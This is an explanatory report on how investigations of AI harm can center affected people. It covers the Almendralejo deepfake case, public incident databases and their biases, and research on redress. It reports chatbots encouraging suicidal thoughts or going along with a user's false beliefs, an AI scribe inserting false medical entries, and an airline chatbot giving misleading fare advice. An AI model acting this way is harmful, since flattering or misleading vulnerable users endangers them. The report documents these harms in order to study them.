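# Centering affected people when investigating harms caused by AI systems

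## What it means to center affected people

When an AI system harms someone, the investigators usually work for the company that made the system, a regulator, the police, a court or a newspaper. Centering affected people means running the investigation so that the harmed person can give their account safely, learn what the investigators found and receive a remedy. The idea draws on two older fields, health care for trauma survivors and the law on victims of crime. It is harder to apply to AI because the harmed person may never have used the system and may not know that it exists.

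Three examples show why centering affected people is difficult. In September 2023, a schoolgirl in Almendralejo, Spain, learned that a fake nude picture of her was circulating. Local boys had made it with a "nudification" app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes. A chatbot user comes to believe something untrue, and the chatbot agrees whenever the subject comes up. A loan applicant is refused and never learns that an algorithm scored the application.

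Each is an affected person, meaning anyone harmed by an AI system, whether a user, someone the system depicted or judged, or a close relative of someone harmed. Only the chatbot user had chosen to use the system involved. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and used Almendralejo as a worked example. It points out that the girls never used the app, so safeguards that depend on who the user is could not have protected them.

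The three people also differ in what they can know. The girl can tell at once that the picture is false, but somebody has to show it to her first. The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) warns in its guidance on using other people's images that the person shown usually doesn't know an AI service is processing their picture. The chatbot user has a full transcript, but a parent or partner may notice a problem sooner, because the harm lies in what the user has come to believe. The loan applicant knows the outcome but not its cause. Only the lender, the firm that sold the scoring system, or an authority able to compare many applications could find the cause.

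People who know they have been harmed may still not report it. One Almendralejo mother, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Spain*, described girls having anxiety attacks in silence, "afraid to tell and be blamed for it".

### The Almendralejo case

*¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025) quotes and analyzes the juvenile court's judgment, which gives the best account of what the boys did. In August or September 2023 they took girls' photographs from social media profiles and ran them through at least two tools, the website ClothOff and a bot, which they had found through links on the messaging service Telegram. The tools joined the girls' faces to naked bodies. The boys then shared the results in two WhatsApp groups.

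The girls' families found out bit by bit. One mother told the BBC that her 14-year-old came out of school and said topless photos of her were circulating. When the mother asked whether she had ever taken any, the girl said no, these were fakes, and there were fakes of other girls in her class too. According to the BBC's *AI-generated naked child images shock Spanish town of Almendralejo* (2023), the story became public only when another mother, Miriam Al Adib, a gynecologist who already had a large online following, posted a video telling the girls that it was not their fault. Women in other countries wrote to her that the same thing had happened to them and they did not know what to do. She said the only difference was that "in Almendralejo we have made a fuss about it".

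Parents went to the police, and the AEPD opened its own investigation after reading about the images in the press, according to The Star's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025). In June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz found fifteen boys responsible for twenty child pornography offenses and twenty offenses of degrading treatment, one of each for every girl. It gave the boys a year of supervised release with lessons on sexuality, equality and the use of technology, and had their phones wiped before returning them. The AEPD later fined one of the boys 2,000 euros, which it cut to 1,200 when he admitted responsibility and paid.

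This served the girls well in some ways but not in others. The judgment rested on an agreed plea. AIthropology Lab's *A profile picture was all it took* (2026) reports the explanation of the association that advised the families, which said they had accepted the plea because it spared their daughters a trial. But without a trial, there was no hearing at which the girls could describe how the pictures had affected them. Sánchez Benítez was surprised to find nothing in the judgment about compensation, and did not know whether the families had given up their claims or kept them for a civil court. The court counted 20 girls, although in the first days one mother had spoken of a support group for the parents of 28.

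The case did not stop the app either. In March 2026, Spanish authorities were investigating the use of ClothOff against at least 18 girls at a school in Almería, according to *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A European Union ban on AI systems that generate sexual content without consent took effect on December 2, 2026, more than three years after the mothers spoke up. *Qué hacer si te encuentras tu cara o la de un menor* (2023), a guide by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es that was updated the day after the ban took effect, describes the ban and where a depicted person can complain.

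### The terms and where they come from

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure is alleged to have caused harm or nearly done so. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes a stricter definition, under which the system must actually have led, directly or indirectly, to the harm; if harm is only plausible, the event counts as a "hazard". A person who has just discovered a fake picture, or been refused a loan, can seldom show that an AI system led to the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) starts from the allegation instead. Editors of that database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they do not rule on whether every claim is true.

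A direct report is an account of harm submitted by the affected person or by someone acting for them. A mother's complaint to a regulator is a direct report, but a newspaper article that quotes her is not, because the journalist decides what to include.

"Trauma-informed" got its most widely used definition from American health policy. In 2014 the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, a US federal agency known as SAMHSA, published *SAMHSA's Concept of Trauma and Guidance for a Trauma-Informed Approach*. It asks an organization to do four things: realize how common trauma is, recognize its signs, respond by building that knowledge into its policies, and resist traumatizing people again. Six principles go with them:

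- safety
- trustworthiness and transparency
- peer support
- collaboration and mutuality
- empowerment, voice and choice
- attention to cultural, historical and gender issues

SAMHSA wrote its trauma-informed framework for mental health and addiction services and intended other sectors, such as schools and criminal justice, to adapt it. A trauma-informed investigation of AI harm is designed so that people who have been through trauma can take part without avoidable further distress.

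Nobody is accused of wrongdoing in a clinic, and none of the six principles covers how an investigator should weigh conflicting accounts. The law on victims is a better guide for this. In 1985 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration of Basic Principles of Justice for Victims of Crime and Abuse of Power. It calls on states to tell victims about the timing and progress of their cases, let them present their views when their interests are at stake, and protect their privacy and safety. A person can count as a victim even if nobody has identified or convicted the offender, and the term can extend to close family. A second set of principles, from 2005, lists five forms of reparation: restoring the victim's earlier situation, compensation, rehabilitation, "satisfaction" (which includes apologies and public acknowledgment of the facts), and guarantees that the violation will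 not recur.

Neither text binds states as a treaty would. The 2005 principles concern gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war, which are much more severe than a refused loan. For AI, they serve as a vocabulary for describing responses to harm. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, cite them when they sort the responses to AI harm into acknowledging it, attributing responsibility, providing a remedy and reforming the system behind it.

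The term "victim-centered" joins the two traditions. A victim-centered process is organized around the harmed person's safety, wishes, and need for information and remedy, as well as the institution's need to establish facts. Secondary harm is further harm caused by the process itself, whether by reporting, being investigated or seeking compensation. The Almendralejo families wanted to avoid the secondary harm of a trial. Redress is what is done for the harmed person, such as a correction, removal of a picture, an apology, compensation or a new decision.

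### What a direct report can do

A direct report from a harmed person can warn of a new problem, sometimes one that professionals have missed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an emergency room study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and families helped identify some. A warning can be useful even if it is anonymous.

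Involving an affected person can supply evidence, such as a screenshot, a date, a phone number or the original photograph. It can also start a remedy, which normally requires a name because an institution has to know whose record to correct or whom to compensate. And it can give the person a say in what happens next, including the choice to stop.

These uses conflict. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals for reporting systems, learning from incidents and holding someone accountable for them, and find that few systems manage both. A company that fears a fine, for example, will not volunteer its mistakes to the agency that could fine it. Neither goal guarantees anything to the person who was harmed. When the offender is fined, the girl in the picture does not receive the money.

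A complaint that another Spanish mother made to the AEPD shows how much the uses can differ. On October 18, 2023, a friend sent her daughter a screenshot showing that a boy was sharing a photograph of the girl, taken from her Instagram story and altered to make her look naked. The mother complained the same day. The AEPD's *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento* describes what followed. The agency accepted the complaint within a week and asked her where the picture had been shared and how she knew who was responsible. She had only the screenshot, and sent it again. The agency then asked the phone company who held the number. The company answered in February 2024, and in March the account holder said that their 13-year-old son used the phone. In May the agency searched the internet for the picture and found no copy. It opened formal proceedings in April 2025 and issued a warning to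 the boy that autumn, two years after the complaint.

The report provided useful evidence, since one screenshot led to the sender, but it did far less for the girl. The decision orders a warning to the boy and notice of it to his parent. Spanish law, which the decision quotes, would also have let the agency order corrective measures. There may have been nothing left to remove, though an internet search would not find copies saved on classmates' phones. None of the recorded steps was an attempt to identify the tool that made the picture, so the complaint did not serve as a warning about the product. The file shows no exchange with the mother after November 2023, and it does not show anyone asking her or her daughter what they wanted.

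### Proof and fairness to the accused

The main worry about centering affected people, and a serious one, is that an account of harm does not prove what caused it. Someone who has been badly hurt can be wrong about who or what was responsible. Atherton and McGregor caution that calling a system "implicated" in an incident does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect.

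The worry applies differently in each of the three opening cases. The schoolgirl's account is close to conclusive on the central fact, that the body in the picture is not hers, but it is much weaker evidence of who made the picture and with what. A chatbot transcript proves what the system wrote, but it cannot show what the user would have come to believe without the chatbot, especially if they were already unwell. The loan applicant's account establishes that the loan was refused, but there may have been a lawful reason for the refusal.

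The accused are owed fairness even when the accusation is accurate. The mother who complained to the AEPD had named the right boy, but the agency was right to check, because the phone account was in a parent's name and the person behind it turned out to be a child. The agency gave him a chance to respond, which he did not take, and chose a warning over a fine because at 13 he might not have fully understood that what he did was unlawful. Sánchez Benítez objects that in the Almendralejo case the AEPD fined a boy whom the juvenile court had already sentenced for the same acts, which may breach the rule against punishing a person twice. The 1985 UN declaration provides that victims should be able to put their views "without prejudice to the accused".

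Investigators should still include harmed people, but they should ask for more proof as the consequences of acting on a report grow. One unverified report is enough to start looking for others like it. A platform needs little more to take down an intimate picture while someone checks the complaint, because it can restore the picture if the removal was a mistake. Punishing a named person or declaring a product defective requires evidence to which the other side has had a chance to respond.

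## Whose harms reach the public AI incident databases

People can search public incident databases to find out whether a particular AI harm has happened before. Three of these databases cover harm of every kind: the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor; and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. All three depend on published sources, mainly news articles, so a harm has to become public before they can record it. They usually include the harmed person's own account only to the extent that a journalist, lawyer or official passed it on.

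### How the databases find and count incidents

AIID relies on people to send in links. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 123 named contributors made 4,932, or 84 percent, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors made the other 934. Most submissions are news articles, though some are academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, but some search for incidents with keyword alerts, or with machine translation for stories in other languages. The contributors follow the news about AI, and probably few of them were themselves harmed in the incidents they submit.

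Human editors then decide what to publish. Atherton and McGregor give them five criteria: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. For each accepted case, an editor writes a description of about 500 characters and tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

The OECD's monitor runs mostly on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models read the summary of each AI-related event and classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the majority determines the event's label, so if two out of three articles describe only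 a possible harm, the whole event becomes a hazard. The software picks three articles by how highly each outlet ranks in its country, and another model uses them to write the title, the summary and the list of affected groups. About 1,000 events go in each day, and the OECD's page gives both 10 and 30 as the number that come out. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

AIAAIC, like AIID, takes submissions from the public and reviews them before publishing. Its scope is wider because it includes controversies, such as the one over Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, which excludes harms that stay private.

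Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Different counting rules explain part of the gap. AIID's editors attach every later article, lawsuit or official inquiry about an event to a single entry. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a follow-up published the next week will likely be counted as a separate event. The software also lets through articles about trends rather than a single event.

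*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives newer and cleaner totals. The researchers collected records from all three databases in September 2026, removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to it, and merged records of the same event. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. In the same month, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1,697, but this is not a count of incidents because editors retire some entry numbers when they merge duplicates.

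### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm occurs and someone could notice it.
- Attribution: someone recognizes it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: a record of the harm exists and survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
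- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A harm that passed all six appeared on the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) in September 2026. An Australian patient, at her first appointment with a urologist, agreed to let an AI system (an "AI scribe") transcribe the conversation. The system added a false statement that she used psychedelic mushrooms. She discovered the error, and she knew that AI had been used because the clinic had asked for her consent. The mistake remained in her medical record as evidence. She spoke to the Australian broadcaster ABC, which ran the story in August, and the article entered AIID the following month. The case easily met the editors' tests because it involved one event, one system and one harmed person.

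To show how a harm can go unrecorded, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. Like the refused loan applicant described earlier, these applicants cannot see the cause, so most cases stop at the first two filters. The lender holds any useful records and has little reason to publish them. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist reports it. Eventually the lender replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

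Even a researcher who proved the pattern might not get it into AIID as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, unless the source identifies particular events. This rule is a sensible way to keep entries comparable, but it works much better for the patient than for the loan applicant, because a single refusal may look ordinary.

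The losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that harms to one group have an 80 percent chance of passing each of six filters and harms to another group have a 40 percent chance. About 26 percent of the first group's harms would reach the database, compared with about 0.4 percent of the second group's, a 64-fold difference.

Mengesha and colleagues list "victim voice" among the biases but do not define it. The meaning is fairly clear from their profile of the harms most likely to be recorded, which are sudden, dramatic, plainly caused by AI, and happen to well-resourced, English-speaking and vocal people. A harm is more likely to become an entry if the person it happened to is able and willing to speak in public. The Almendralejo case became news because one mother had a large online following and used it. Girls whose families kept quiet, perhaps for good reasons,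 are much less likely to appear in any database.

When people speak up about a harm, the databases can record the event without recording their account of it. In the field for harmed parties, AIID's editors first enter a group, such as "elderly scam victims", and add a person's name only when it helps readers understand the case. On AIAAIC's public form, submitters are asked to describe the impact and name the organizations affected. Neither database's form has a question about what the harmed person wants to happen.

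### A handful of cases and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tried out their method on chatbot conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many such conversations each year involved a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database (AIID). It found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025: six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three safety tests of chatbots, and three composite stories about wider patterns. Because two of the composite stories involved very large numbers, the model's estimate of the harm recorded for 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 instances. The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates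 and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No public source gives the number of conversations, so they built an estimate in three steps.

1. They worked out how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to such services and the share of its users who live in the US. The result was about 34 million in January 2024 and about 243 million in December 2025.
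2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot and every week. It implies about 51,000 such conversations a week at the start of the period and about 365,000 at the end.
3. From OpenAI's comparisons of its own models, they estimated that about 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, about 20 percent in August and September, and about 8 percent from October.

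They then added up the months of each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated US conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, such thoughts | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Second row as a share of the first | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

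The first row is the exposure, the number of uses in which the harm could have occurred. Exposure tripled from one year to the next, while the number of bad conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, an increase of 1.6 million. The share of conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent. On these estimates, chatbots did more harm in total but became safer per conversation. Someone who looked only at the database entries or the second row would instead conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to each user.

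The yearly totals also do not show when the trend reversed. Multiplying the paper's inputs gives about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. Most of the four million in 2025 must have occurred before August, when OpenAI released a newer model. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

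All of this depends on generous assumptions. The estimate treats every chatbot as ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking and companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may respond differently. It also treats teenagers and adults alike, counts one conversation per person per week, and assumes that people used the default model. OpenAI measured its bad responses on conversations it called "challenging", so the 60 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers allowed for errors of a factor of two in their harm figures and a factor of 1.5 in their exposure figures. Their simulation then gave a 59 percent chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, a 10 percent chance that both had grown, and a 32 percent chance that the data were inconclusive.

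The estimate of four million counts conversations, and nobody knows how many of them led to an injury, so it doesn't show that the databases missed four million cases. The database entries mostly concern people who died or were hurt. The gap between the two figures suggests that a chatbot's bad answer almost never becomes an entry unless it leads to serious harm. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports are inadequate for harms this private, and that surveys and data from the companies are needed instead.

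### Children's harms without children's accounts

Jiao and colleagues examined individual entries and found 1,331 incidents involving children, which show how much the record depends on who reports an incident. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47. To qualify, an incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and be described in enough detail for the researchers to classify what went wrong.

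The researchers gave each incident one code for the harm to the individual child, one for any wider harm to society, and one for the main failure behind it. After a pilot, two members of the team coded the incidents independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones, so the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. They also flagged incidents in which reports could not confirm how far the harm had gone. Agreement on this flag was weaker still, at 0.58 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa.

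The largest group, with 475 incidents, concerned how AI systems depicted children or treated their dignity and identity. Of these, 316 involved sexualized images and 131 involved sexual exploitation. Psychological harm came second with 409 incidents, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what gets reported. A fake nude that circulates at a school has a date and perhaps a police file, while a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot has neither and may never give journalists anything to write about.

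None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Every entry relies on a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform to report what happened, which the researchers call a substantive gap in the evidence. The gap also affects the coding. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded this as a loss of rights and freedoms because nobody was physically injured, which is reasonable when each incident gets only one code. But if asked directly, the student might have said the main harm was fear, embarrassment or something no adult had considered.

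For 112 incidents, the published reports gave too little detail for the team to assign any category of individual harm. The team also did not record whether the harmed child had used the system or had only appeared in a picture, or whether each case came to light through the press, a court or a school. Knowing how cases came to light would help show which routes work for children.

### Missing countries, workers and details

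Agarwal and Nene examined AIID and AIAAIC as they stood in May 2024 and submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. They listed nine gaps:

- no standard definitions or categories
- bias and inconsistency in how people classify incidents
- too few data fields, and incompatible ones
- little motive to report
- a narrow base of people reporting
- poor arrangements for sharing data
- sectors with too little coverage, such as telecoms and electricity supply
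- countries with too little coverage
- low awareness that the databases exist

Four named people had reported half of AIID's 657 incidents, and its most frequent sources were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. The United States, the United Kingdom and China accounted for about 60 percent of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, with the United States alone at 47 percent. The two databases shared only six fields. In 2024, only AIID had a field for the harmed party and only AIAAIC had one for the country, so a researcher could not use the fields of either database alone to find out both who had been harmed and where.

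The nine gaps do not include the lack of accounts from harmed people themselves, and the proposed remedies would help only a little with it. Agarwal and Nene recommend standards that would let AI applications report incidents automatically, so that reports come from more sources. That could help a chatbot user, who is in contact with the application, but not a girl depicted in a fake nude.

The geographic imbalance has lasted. African countries, where more than 1.5 billion people live, accounted for about 1.3 percent of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 percent of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026, as Iradukunda (2026) reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Most of the recorded African incidents were deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are relatively easy to spot. Iradukunda attributes the gap to how few people in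 Africa monitor AI harms, not to the editors, who already scan African news outlets and fact-checking services. Without that monitoring, a harm inside a bank or a government office may never become public. Language adds to the problem everywhere, since the sources behind all three databases are predominantly in English, as Jiao and colleagues note. They did not code countries or regions, so they cannot say which children their results leave out.

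A harm can also be in a database but hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers. AIID had no way to filter for them, so he downloaded all 721 incidents then available, searched the articles for words such as "hiring" and "firing", and read the results. He found 57 incidents. The word "compensation" matched 33 incidents, but only 11 concerned workers, and many of the rest involved other matters, such as settlements with consumers. The OECD's monitor did have a label for workers, which returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024, but it covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and people who build AI systems.

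News framing made the search harder. After Amazon's experimental hiring tool turned out to discriminate against women, some journalists blamed biased data and others wrote about how well algorithms judge people. An editor working from these articles may not tag the event as a harm to job applicants. Ledford also suspects that heavy coverage of disputes such as the Hollywood strikes over generative AI makes some industries look more affected than they are.

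Companies do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings that US-listed companies must make to the securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Those filings exist to inform investors, so harm to other people tends to appear only when it could cost the company money.

### The editors' dilemmas, and their defense

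In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), AIID's editors describe four recurring problems in their work. Each affects how harmed people appear in the database.

The dates of an incident are often unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families ended. AIID's editors also had to choose between one entry for the whole affair and a separate entry for every family, and they chose one. This makes the scandal easy to look up, but any count of incidents treats many different experiences as a single item.

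The same system can also fail repeatedly. A popular chatbot that rarely makes a certain mistake will still make it with thousands of people, too many for editors to write an entry for each. AIID therefore uses "variants", lighter records for new events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms.

Some harms fall on society at large and may not be noticeable in any one person's life. The editors give the example of a report that YouTube's recommendations steered videos alleging election fraud toward the viewers already most skeptical of the result. AIID includes such cases, but it is hard to identify who was harmed.

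Finally, some facts cannot be established. A company may have kept no logs, or may have changed the model since. No one can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues argue that aviation and cybersecurity investigators work under similar uncertainty, and that AI databases should still record incidents and note what is in doubt.

The editors also have a good answer to the complaint that they leave out the harmed person's voice: they built the database for a different purpose, to make similar incidents less likely. The AI Incident Database's *About* page compares it to the records of failures that the transport sector and later the computer industry built up. An engineer who wants to avoid repeating a failure needs to know which system did what, and in what setting. One well-documented case may be enough for that. A thousand private complaints about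 the same fault might add little to the engineer's understanding of it, though they would be good evidence of how often it happens.

Relying on published sources also protects people. If anyone could post without such a source, they could accuse a named person or company of anything, or share a victim's name and story without asking. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute, to leave out a private person's name when it adds nothing, and to revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines it.

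This defense is strongest for AIID, where a person reads each source. Even there, the editors check that the source supports the entry and do not investigate the event. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles' claims. Newsrooms, courts and regulators therefore do most of the checking before an incident reaches the databases. That is practical for a small staff, but it leaves out anyone whose story no newsroom or court took up, however good their evidence. It also makes the databases less useful for their own purpose, because engineers and lawmakers will learn mostly about the failures that made news. Atherton and McGregor accept much of this. They describe AIID as a selective record and warn researchers that a lack of entries for a country or an industry does not mean that no incidents took place there.

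### Submitting a report without press coverage

Whether harmed people can get their case into a database without going to the press depends on the database. The OECD's monitor offered no way to do this when the OECD described its methods in 2025, though an open submission process was in development. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues still described news articles as the monitor's only source.

AIAAIC accepts reports from the public through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and promises to treat every report in strict confidence. In November 2025, the form required the sender's real name, an email address and links to "high quality, trusted" news, research, investigations or similar coverage. An affected person could therefore use it only if someone else had already published something about the case.

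AIID comes closest to accepting a direct report. Anyone may submit one, even anonymously, and press coverage isn't required, but the form asks for a web address because every entry needs a public source. Atherton and McGregor prefer official documents such as court filings and regulators' notices, then independent reporting, and lastly firsthand social media posts. They accept a post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. They advise against screenshots whose origin can't be traced.

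An affected person can therefore get their case into AIID without a journalist, but only by making the harm public. The patient with the false drug record might do that by writing a post about it, but a schoolgirl in a fake nude would have to reveal online that the picture exists. The Spanish mother's complaint to the AEPD began with a screenshot, which AIID's editors would probably have turned down. They could have used the agency's written decision, which came two years later.

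## What followed for people harmed in recorded incidents

Researchers have also used the public databases, which hold some information about what happened after an incident, to find out whether harmed people received any redress. In one well-documented case, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and he paid full fare. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, trace the events from news reports. A representative admitted that the chatbot had given misleading information, and the airline said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt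 about 812 Canadian dollars.

Moffatt's case is one of the few recorded incidents that addressed all four of the goals Xiao and colleagues use to sort responses to AI harm. The airline's admission was acknowledgment, the tribunal's finding was attribution of responsibility, the payment was a remedy, and the promised update was reform.

### Coding the responses to 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues took every complete entry that people had submitted to AIAAIC before December 2024. Three researchers read the summaries, followed the links to news articles where necessary, and listed what each party had done after the incident. They excluded incidents that had led only to talk, such as a public statement or an investigation without consequences, and drew 200 at random from the remaining 671. They sorted the actions in these into ten types and grouped the types under the four goals. They then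 checked 20 more incidents and found no new types.

The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to analyze the whole collection. The model extracted the actions and actors from the text about each incident, then identified which of the ten types were present and who had initiated them. On a test sample of 200 cases, 20 for each type, its labels matched those of human coders 87 percent of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79 percent of the time on who had taken it.

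| Goal | Action | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment (54%) | Statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51% |
| | Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| | Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Reform (28%) | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| | Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| | Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
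| | Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |
| Remedy (15%) | Penalty | 114 | 11% |
| | Compensation | 65 | 6% |

Many incidents involved several actions, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

The label "acknowledgment" is used loosely, because it covers any statement from the company, even one that denies everything. When Tesla was sued over a crash involving its automated driving system, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault, and this counted as acknowledgment just as an apology would.

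"Remedy" is misleading in a different way, since it includes fines paid to the state, criminal charges and dismissals. Only 6 percent of incidents led to compensation, so in about 9 percent the "remedy" was a penalty that gave the harmed person nothing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that led to both a penalty and compensation. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the US road safety regulator and separately settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. Either payment would count as remedy in this coding.

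The category also leaves out things that harmed people may want more than money. A schoolgirl shown in a fake nude most urgently needs the picture taken down. Xiao and colleagues discuss removal as a remedy, but their totals must count it as reform, because the other three reform actions occurred in at most 238 incidents (22 percent), too few to account for the reform total. Counting removals as remedies instead would raise the share of incidents with a remedy to 26 percent at most. Corrected decisions also have no obvious place among the ten types. In 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades, which British universities use for admissions. Within days, the government gave students their teachers' assessments instead, which was probably worth more to most of them than a payment.

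### How far to trust the figure for compensation

The finding that 6 percent of incidents led to compensation is uncertain, partly because the language model makes mistakes. It got 16 of 20 test cases on compensation right. Half of those cases involved compensation, which is rare in the full collection, so the test gives no usable margin of error for the 6 percent.

The count is probably too low because companies often settle privately, and a database built from news misses settlements that nobody announces. Even known settlements may have undisclosed terms. Pi and colleagues describe one such deal, reached through mediation after civil society groups sued over antisemitic suggestions in Google's search box. Many other lawsuits were still in progress when Xiao and colleagues collected their data, so any payments in those cases came too late to be counted.

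AIAAIC also includes controversies in which there may be no identifiable injured person to compensate, such as criticism of the startup Moodbeam for monitoring employees' emotions. A fairer calculation would divide the number of people compensated by the number whose losses could be compensated. Nobody has done this calculation, but the result would probably be higher than 6 percent.

In a larger but rougher check, Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model read the first article linked to each of 9,705 entries in AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The model found no reported response in 2,803 of them. Among the 6,893 entries the researchers then classified, between 12.6 and 15.8 percent, depending on the database, mentioned a financial or market response. This category covers compensation, but also removing a product from an app store or halting its sale. The first article usually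 appears long before any payment. The researchers also warn that a report of an action does not prove that anyone carried it out.

### Where harmed people take part

Xiao and colleagues also recorded who initiated each action. For six of the ten actions, the table shows the percentage of all 1,060 incidents in which each group initiated the action.

| | Public outcry | Lawsuit | Investigation | Compensation | Design change | Law or policy change |
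|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 2.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmed people who had not used the system | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advocacy groups | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulators and government bodies | 0.2 | 2.2 | 20.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.7 |

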